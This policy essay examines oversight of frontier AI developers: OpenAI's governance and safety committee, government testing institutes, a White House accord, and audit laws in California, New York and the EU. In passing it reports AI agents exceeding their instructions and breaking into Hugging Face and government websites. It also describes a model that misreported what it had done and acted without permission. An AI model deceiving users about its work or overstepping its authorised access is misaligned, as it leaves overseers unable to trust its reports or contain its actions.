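One reading is that the board was right about Altman and lost to people with more money. Testimony in a lawsuit heard in May 2026 gives this some support. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, brought the suit. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal. Murati testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. McCauley described a "culture of lying" and said Altman had misled people about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model.

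This last accusation would matter most to a safety monitor. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance, testified that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be harmless. But he was answering a hypothetical question from Musk's side, and it was not his role to say whether Altman had done this. Altman told the court that he believed he was trustworthy. When a lawyer asked whether business associates had called him a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that," according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

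On the opposing reading, the board behaved badly and the staff were right to force it out. The main evidence is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the firm found that the board had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease problems among managers and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that the decision arose from a loss of trust and not from concerns about safety, security or the pace of development.

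The review found that the directors had acted within their discretion and that their public statement had described their reasons accurately. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", a finding his supporters tend to quote. But a board may reasonably dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, even when nothing forces it to.

Like Gujarat's auditors, WilmerHale was also chosen by people with a stake in its findings. OpenAI (2023) states that Taylor and Summers, the two newcomers on the board created by the deal, chose the firm and oversaw the review. A finding that Altman should be removed would have reopened the crisis they had joined the board to end. OpenAI published only a summary, as OODA Loop (2024) reported, so outsiders cannot check how well the 30,000 documents support it. The trial testimony carried the opposite risk of bias, because the case was brought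 by a competitor who wanted the court to remove Altman, but the witnesses were under oath and Altman's lawyers could question them.

The two readings are easier to reconcile than their supporters suggest. The directors probably had real grounds for distrusting Altman, but they prepared badly for what would follow. Giving him notice would have been fairer, but it would also have given him more time to organise the response that defeated them. Their worst mistake was staying silent after the announcement, when they no longer needed surprise. The staff's letter is weak evidence that Altman was innocent, because employees could think the company needed him back whatever he had done. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that she had understood his return to be the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart.

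### What the attorneys general secured

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its non-profit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), and a separate non-profit would do charitable work. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, objected, and OpenAI agreed to keep the non-profit in charge. OpenAI and the attorneys general settled the terms in late October 2025.

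The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent in the company, then worth $130 billion (CalMatters (2025)). Microsoft got 27 per cent (Virginia Business, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025)). The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors regardless of the size of its stake.

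The most important safety power belongs to the Safety and Security Committee. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes it a committee of the non-profit and lets it require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. When OpenAI (2024) set up the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

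In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates, checked what was publicly known about each term. Its findings were mixed on the terms that matter most for oversight.

| Term | Position by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | In place |
| Directors consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security | In the company's charter, but the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents raise doubts about practice |
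| The committee can halt a release | In place, and the committee has formally asked for delays |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings | Kolter holds the post and presumably has this right |
| The company supplies the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs | No public evidence of any staff for overseeing the company |
| Within a year, a second director sits only on the foundation's board | Nobody named |
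| The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | No report yet |

The rule that committee members consider only the mission doesn't quite make the committee a single-risk monitor. OpenAI's mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, so members can count the benefits lost when a useful model arrives late, but not the cost to shareholders.

The foundation has a financial reason to avoid a long delay to an important model, though. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September, and such a delay could reduce the amount it can give away. The stake could also help the foundation in a dispute with the company, since the 2023 board had no comparable wealth, but nearly all of that wealth is tied up in the company itself.

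The overlap between the two boards is more worrying. Until September 2026, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so to dismiss the company's directors, most of the foundation's directors would have had to dismiss themselves. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the company. The 2023 dismissal looks like an attempt to do so, though its failure tends to support his argument.

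Paul Christiano's arrival may reduce the overlap. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote on 9 September that he was joining the non-profit's board and its safety committee. He helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, and later founded METR's parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center. He put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The committee therefore has at least one member who is unlikely to approve a model just to be agreeable.

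If Christiano sits only on the foundation's board, that would satisfy Delaware's version of the term about a second director. California's version calls for a "current" director, which seems to mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

The attorneys general are also a kind of ally that the 2023 board lacked. Senior people from the company must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and the foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, which is long enough for the state to go to court. But the terms protect the committee less firmly than they protect the foundation's shares. The foundation must warn California before materially changing the committee's authority, but does not need the state's consent. California also wants OpenAI to stay. The agreement praises the jobs and tax revenue the company brings, and its first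 condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state.

Musk's lawsuit has not changed any of this so far. He argued that the company had sidelined the non-profit, but in May 2026 the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

### How the committee has used its powers

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony at that trial, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. On many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, and these requests had also caused delays. He said the company had not pushed back.

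This is encouraging, and it suggests that the committee has one advantage over the 2023 board. That board's main power was to dismiss the chief executive, and using it gave the whole company a reason to revolt. Few engineers would resign over a request for two more weeks of tests. But Kolter did not say which models the committee had delayed, for how long or why. The company may have accepted the requests because it respects the committee, or because they caused it little inconvenience.

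Much less is known about what the committee did before the Hugging Face incident. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain agents. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the company's investigation. That is a lot of work for a committee of part-time directors with no staff, though Transluce's review will give them some outside help.

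It is also unclear how much power the committee has before a model is released. OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the attack, so a right to halt releases would not have stopped the company's most serious known incident. The agreement with California gives the committee oversight of development and an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines this right. The committee could have ordered a stop to the July tests, where the incident began, if the right covers training and internal testing, but not if it covers only releases.

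When a lawyer at the trial asked whether the foundation had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer did not make the foundation sound like an active overseer.

### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

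Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become worse in two ways. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models instead.

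The committee exists to make decisions like this one, but the public evidence does not show that it made this decision or took any part in it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers and quotes Jain, who works for the company, but does not mention the committee. Kolter testified in May, before this delay, so it cannot be one of the two formal delays he described.

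OpenAI could have shelved the model without the committee. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for deciding when a model is safe, an internal group of managers recommends safeguards, the leaders accept or reject them, and the committee oversees the decision. The leaders may have followed their own researchers' advice. They may also have shelved the model because they expected the committee to reject it, in which case the committee's power influenced the decision even if it never held a vote.

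They had other reasons to be careful. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. A release that went wrong that autumn would have badly hurt the company, so safety and commercial interest may well have favoured the same decision.

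If managers stopped the model on their own, that is good evidence about the managers in September 2026, but little evidence of what would happen if they wanted to release a model and the committee did not. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on the mission, due around the end of October 2026, to disclose when and how the committee has required safeguards or delayed a model. It also wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee will keep its contractual rights if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it is reportedly planning to do in 2027 or sooner.

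## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

In November 2023, around the first international summit on AI safety, Britain and the United States each announced a public institute to test frontier models. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so they don't need fees from developers or donations. But they do need developers to provide the models, and they work for political leaders who want AI companies to invest in their country and stay ahead of foreign rivals.

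### Two institutes and their missions

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. METR raised about seven times the American institute's annual budget in commitments in six months. By 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff, while ABC News calls the American one "tiny" and says people have been leaving.

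| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name in 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Later names | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
| Parent department | Science, Innovation and Technology | Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
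| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Its own power to demand a model or block a release | None | None |

The institutes' missions changed along with their names. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the institute there to concentrate on serious threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and other crime. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

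*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a shift in the United States from safety towards standards and innovation, as part of a wider loosening of federal oversight. CAISI still had to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also told it to assess foreign AI systems and help resist foreign rules that would burden American technology. Resisting foreign rules is normal work for a trade department, but it is an odd task for an agency that is supposed to find faults in American companies' products.

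### What the agreements allow

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the American institute in August 2024. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

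In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, these cover joint research and testing before and after release, and developers may supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This access is valuable because the public version of a model may refuse to explain how to make a weapon even though it could, and anyone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards will have access to that ability.

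The best evidence that this testing is useful comes from 2025. In September, OpenAI said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws after it was released. The British institute also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, but for less than a week, which Charnock and colleagues criticised as too short.

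The public knows much less about 2026. ABC News reports that CAISI stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and that by August members of Congress were asking why. So outsiders have no good way to tell which unreleased models CAISI has tested under the May agreements, or whether it thought any of them were unsafe.

The rules for the tests are secret as well. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It did not release the text or the metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

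Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a developer that had seen a test's questions could train a model to pass it. But publishing a start date or a list of the companies taking part would not help anyone cheat.

### If a developer refuses

Developers take part in this testing voluntarily, so one that withheld a model would at most be breaking a promise. Leading developers agreed at the 2023 summit that governments should test their models before release, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had not given Britain's institute that access. If a developer withheld a model, or accepted a test and then ignored the result, the institute's staff could do little more than complain to ministers or go public.

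CAISI is in the same position. The executive order behind the American scheme calls on developers to submit new models for review, but Stanciuc notes that it does not make testing mandatory.

Other parts of the American government do have legal powers. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported in July that the Commerce Department had put export controls on Anthropic's new models because of concerns about their offensive cyber capabilities. This is the closest thing to a penalty for a worrying model. CAISI belongs to that department, but it is unclear whether CAISI's tests influenced the decision. Export controls are also a crude safety tool. A developer can lose foreign customers, but the controls don't stop anyone from misusing the model inside the United States or require the developer to fix it.

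On 30 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The FTC can compel executives to answer questions, but the government scientists best placed to know what to ask work at CAISI, which can't compel anyone. If the two worked together more closely, the United States would have something like a real inspector without a new law, though developers would also be more careful about what they volunteered to CAISI.

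### Dependence on developers

The 2024 delays show how an institute can depend on developers for access. A publicly funded institute has no fee to lose, but if it embarrasses a developer, it may get the next model later or with less documentation. The developer could also limit testing without refusing access, for example by giving the institute only five days with a model.

The institutes also depend on the industry for staff. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, was head of AI safety at the American institute before he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both are very well qualified, and a government that refused to hire anyone from the industry would probably get testers who missed things. But a scientist who expects to return to a developer has a reason not to offend it. Waiting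 periods like those Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors would be a small drawback compared with losing the expertise altogether.

### Dependence on ministers

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. He held the post for four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *CAISI director Chris Fall stepping down* cites a Washington Post report that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. In the department's own account, reported in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), an official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

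The director had a conflict of interest, because he had recently worked for two of the companies he would be testing. But he had not hidden his career, and a government worried about industry ties in general would have ruled him out before choosing him. If the Post is right, the objection was to Anthropic in particular, whose chief executive was on bad terms with many of the president's supporters. In that case, the next director has a reason to consider which companies the White House likes.

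His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department expected to name a new director within weeks, but in November the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, was still filling in.

By then the White House was taking more direct control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News later quoted two former officials who said the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally.

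Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that would upset the technology industry. Others think that officials who work closer to the president will have more influence, and perhaps more money. Both could easily be right. If CAISSI found that a model could help to attack the power grid, it would help if the president's advisers heard about it that day. But if they then weakened the finding, nobody outside would notice, because CAISSI no longer publishes its reports. Moving the staff would matter much less if CAISSI still published them.

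Ministers also want their own country to lead in AI. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reports that the stated purpose of this new group of senior officials is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World". CAISI's work had already served that aim. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones, and Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The findings may well have been correct, but Lutnick is also responsible for promoting American exports.

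In a milder British example, Kyle's department announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services and attracting investment on the same day he gave the institute its new name and mission. The minister responsible for testing Anthropic's models would therefore have found a very bad result inconvenient, though this is not evidence that any tester was lenient with Claude.

### The White House accord

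On 29 September 2026, after a summer of disclosures about AI agents breaking into other people's systems, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, so its not signing does not necessarily mean that it objects to outside checks.

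Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It makes sure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal checking team.** A separate team confirms that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
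3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

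This is a reasonable design, and it closely resembles how large companies handle financial controls. It covers training as well as release, so it would have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model that led the attack on Hugging Face. But the companies still choose their own auditors, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Stan notes that it has no penalties or timeline. A company could promise an outside audit in September 2026 and still be looking for an auditor two years later without breaking the agreement. The accord also gives no one outside a company the power to stop a release. As of November, the administration still had not said how it would monitor what the companies did, according to ABC News.

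The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and that Vice President JD Vance spoke in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

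A public promise can still influence developers. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four embedded assessors in November, and it might have admitted fewer without the accord. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could in principle act against a developer that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing. But this would be an indirect way to enforce a safety agreement, and it would depend on an administration that has said it prefers self-policing.

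The administration has reasons to be lenient with the industry. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president. The donation does not prove that anyone softened the accord for OpenAI. The administration also faced public pressure to be stricter, as 73 per cent of Americans in a September poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

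### The board that Trump was considering

On the day of the signing, Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but named no members. By early December there was no sign that the board existed.

Within a week Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force instead. Its four leaders are Ferguson; Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members too. Stan says the Force's job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It has no legal authority or budget, and answers to the president and his chief of staff.

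The Force could become a useful place to settle arguments between departments, but it is a poor substitute for the board because its members all have other demanding jobs and their stated aim is American leadership. In November, ABC News published the White House's account of its work on AI, which mentioned the Force and a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, but not a board.

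### The argument over trusted evaluators

The third layer of the accord raises the question of who would be acceptable as an outside auditor, which people were already arguing about before the signing. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading developers.

Critics also attacked some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. Many members consider AI one of the greatest dangers facing humanity. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Christiano, and an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and that Christiano joined the OpenAI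 board after the investigation ended. Developers and safety officials pointed out that the field has always been small, and that people who have built these models are good at testing them.

The critics make two separate complaints. The one about personal ties is fair, and METR's answer to it is incomplete. An investigator whose husband was about to join OpenAI's board could have had a conflict of interest even if the dates did not overlap, depending on when the couple learned about it.

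The complaint about effective altruism is weaker. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone might exaggerate a risk or ignore a model's benefits, so it is sensible to watch for that. But METR agreed with Anthropic every time the company rated a catastrophic risk as low, which makes it hard to believe that METR exists to spread alarm. The two complaints also imply opposite biases, since an evaluator too friendly with developers would tend to understate risks.

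The FTC's investigation makes this more delicate because it covers METR as well as the companies METR checks. The investigation may be proper. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes it as an inquiry into the technology's potential dangers, and the FTC opened it before the unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so it can't have been a reaction to METR's report on that incident. But a federal investigation will frighten a small non-profit much more than it will frighten OpenAI, and other evaluators may conclude that it is safer not to annoy the government.

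The alternatives that Curi lists have problems of their own:

- **Contractors.** Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI for clients. It is independent of effective altruism, but it would be working for the companies it checked, and the government is one of its main customers. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, makes a good point about current tests, which he thinks measure performance and neglect things like how often a model introduces security flaws into software.
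- **Competitors.** Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. They would have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but also a motive to invent them, and few developers would show a rival their best unreleased model.
- **A famous programmer.** A former Trump adviser proposed John Carmack, who is best known for his work on video games. He has no obvious need to please anyone, but one person can't audit six companies.

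A White House official told Curi that the companies needed to agree on what they wanted, and were free to slow their models down if they were worried. That leaves the companies to choose their own monitor. If the White House picked the evaluators, the evaluators would have to please officials as well as developers. It would be better to publish conflict-of-interest rules covering money, jobs and family ties, and accept any competent organisation that met them, whatever its staff believe about whether AI could end the world.

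Publishing the evidence would also make the evaluators' beliefs matter less. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith". The same argument applies to verdicts about AI.

### What a security mission leaves out

There is a good case for keeping these institutes focused on security risks. CAISI has $10 million a year, which a few projects could use up, so a study of bias in hiring tools would leave less money for studying the risk of biological weapons. Some security tests also require information that only governments may hold. To judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work, a tester needs the right answer, which is a state secret. Some methods that intelligence agencies use to break into computers are also secret. A university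 can test a public model for racial bias without secret information.

That argument justifies studying some subjects first, but not leaving the others unstudied. Academics can show that a model rates otherwise identical job applications differently according to the applicant's name, but they usually can't see the training data that caused the problem or check whether the developer knew about it before release. Developers also have records of which tasks people give to AI, which would be among the best early evidence of its effects on jobs. The institutes could try to get such evidence through their existing agreements. If they did not want to study it themselves, they could pass questions from labour and equality officials on to the developers.

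Even within security, the tests may be too narrow. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the White House framework as a test of models' hacking ability. OpenAI was already testing for that in July, but it did not foresee the attack on Hugging Face. METR looked for means, motive and opportunity in its *Frontier Risk Report*, while a hacking test measures only the means.

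The tests also leave out the benefits. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and that may be a hospital repairing its own systems. If a test measures only how well a model attacks, every improvement will look like a new danger. When the Commerce Department restricts exports of a model because of its cyber abilities, somebody should estimate what foreign hospitals and banks lose by defending themselves with a weaker one. Commerce is better placed than most to make that estimate because it also promotes trade.

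## Laws that would have required outside audits: California, New York and the European Union

The accord that Trump and the AI companies signed in September 2026 calls for outside auditors but, unlike a law, it cannot be enforced. Legislators in California and New York wrote mandatory audits into three bills, yet no American state requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. The European Union has kept a requirement to use outside evaluators, with exemptions, in a voluntary code.

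### SB 1047: from a certificate to a yearly audit

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Under the June 2024 draft, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from 2028 onward before using a model or offering it to the public (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). An auditor accredited by a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued the certificate.

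In August Wiener removed the Division. The bill's supporters explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Anthropic, one of the critics, thought the Division's guidance would be too inflexible for a young technology. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) credits Anthropic's feedback with perhaps the most notable of the revisions.

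The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* no longer required auditors to be accredited, and it would have let developers release a model without waiting for a certificate. But the duty to "annually retain a third-party auditor" would have started in January 2026, two years earlier than in the June draft.

The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, checked the developer's internal controls and listed any breaches of the law in a report. The developer would have had to publish the report and could have redacted it only to protect public safety, trade secrets or information already confidential by law. California's attorney general could have asked for the unredacted version.

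Those terms compare well with the ones METR accepted at Anthropic in November 2026. Under them, Anthropic would probably have claimed that much of the material it removed was a trade secret, so the public might have read no more than it did. But a state official could have read the removed material, which a committee of the British Parliament has so far been unable to do.

The bill would not have fixed the problem that the Gujarat experiment exposed, because each developer would still have chosen and paid its own auditor. An auditor who deliberately or recklessly broke the rules would have faced a fine of at most $50,000 for a first violation. An audit contract could be worth $1 million, so the fine would not have deterred many auditors.

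Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not object to the audits, which the message never mentions. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, fearing it would hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk had cautiously supported it.

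### SB 53: the audit disappears in September

Newsom then asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models, and they recommended outside assessment. In July 2025, amendments to Wiener's next bill, SB 53, added a requirement for annual third-party audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gives the experts' recommendation as the reason for the change. The audit section was still in the bill in late August, when Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) listed the bill's contents.

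The amendments of 5 September removed the audit requirement, though it is unclear who asked for this. The California Legislature's summary of the amended bill covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblowers, but not audits. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

Under the final law, a developer's transparency reports must summarise any third-party evaluations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. So a developer must disclose outside checks but does not have to allow any. The requirement still has some value, because it is awkward for a company to have to publish a report with no outside evaluations in it.

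### The RAISE Act: New York follows California

New York's RAISE Act passed the state legislature in June 2025. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original act required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance and to publish a redacted report. It also banned them from deploying a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed the audit among developers' duties.

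But Hochul had negotiated changes with lawmakers that removed both the audit requirement and the ban, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley says dropping the audit requirement brought New York into line with California, which doesn't have one either.

States have a sensible reason to match their laws, since a developer that faces fifty slightly different sets of paperwork will spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on safety. But New York could also have matched California by waiting for it to add an audit requirement. California had dropped its audit clause for reasons nobody has clearly explained, so New York ended up without one too.

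### The EU Code: outside evaluation with two ways out

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which gives developers one way to show that they comply. Developers can decline to sign it and prove their compliance another way. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Mistral have signed, but Meta has not.

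In the first draft, signatories promised "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the EU's AI Office and outside evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that people involved in the drafting later discussed removing the requirement for outside evaluators, but the final version kept it. According to a wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip the outside evaluators if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it cannot appoint anyone suitably qualified.

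The think tank interface had asked for something close to the second exemption. Its *Position Statement* called for outside assessment by default, unless a four-week search found no qualified assessor. This exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but a developer could abuse it by offering too little time or access to attract a competent one.

The "similarly safe" exemption should matter less for the models people worry about most, because a new flagship is usually more capable than anything before it. But developers will judge similarity partly by scores on standard tests, and two models with the same scores can behave differently when they work as agents.

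The Code's duty is also narrower than SB 1047's. Signatories must have outsiders evaluate a model, while an auditor under SB 1047 would have examined whether the whole company was obeying the law.

| Text | Audit duty in an earlier version | What happened to it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Certificate from an accredited auditor before release, from 2028 | Became a yearly audit from 2026; Newsom vetoed the whole bill | Too much bureaucracy (for dropping the accrediting body); choosing models by size (for the veto) |
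| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Annual third-party audit | Dropped in September 2025 | Unclear |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025–26) | Annual independent audit, with a redacted report published | Dropped in March 2026 | Matching California |
| EU Code (2025) | Independent expert testing before deployment | Kept for signatories, with two exemptions | Too few qualified evaluators (interface's argument for an exemption) |

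### What American regulators have instead

California and New York now rely mostly on developers to report on themselves. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and then report on each new model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two states require identical frameworks and reports. New York has also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee its law, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

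The states have different rules on incident reporting and whistleblowers. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, while New York gives them 72 hours. California also protects employees who report violations. New York lawmakers removed similar protections from their bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

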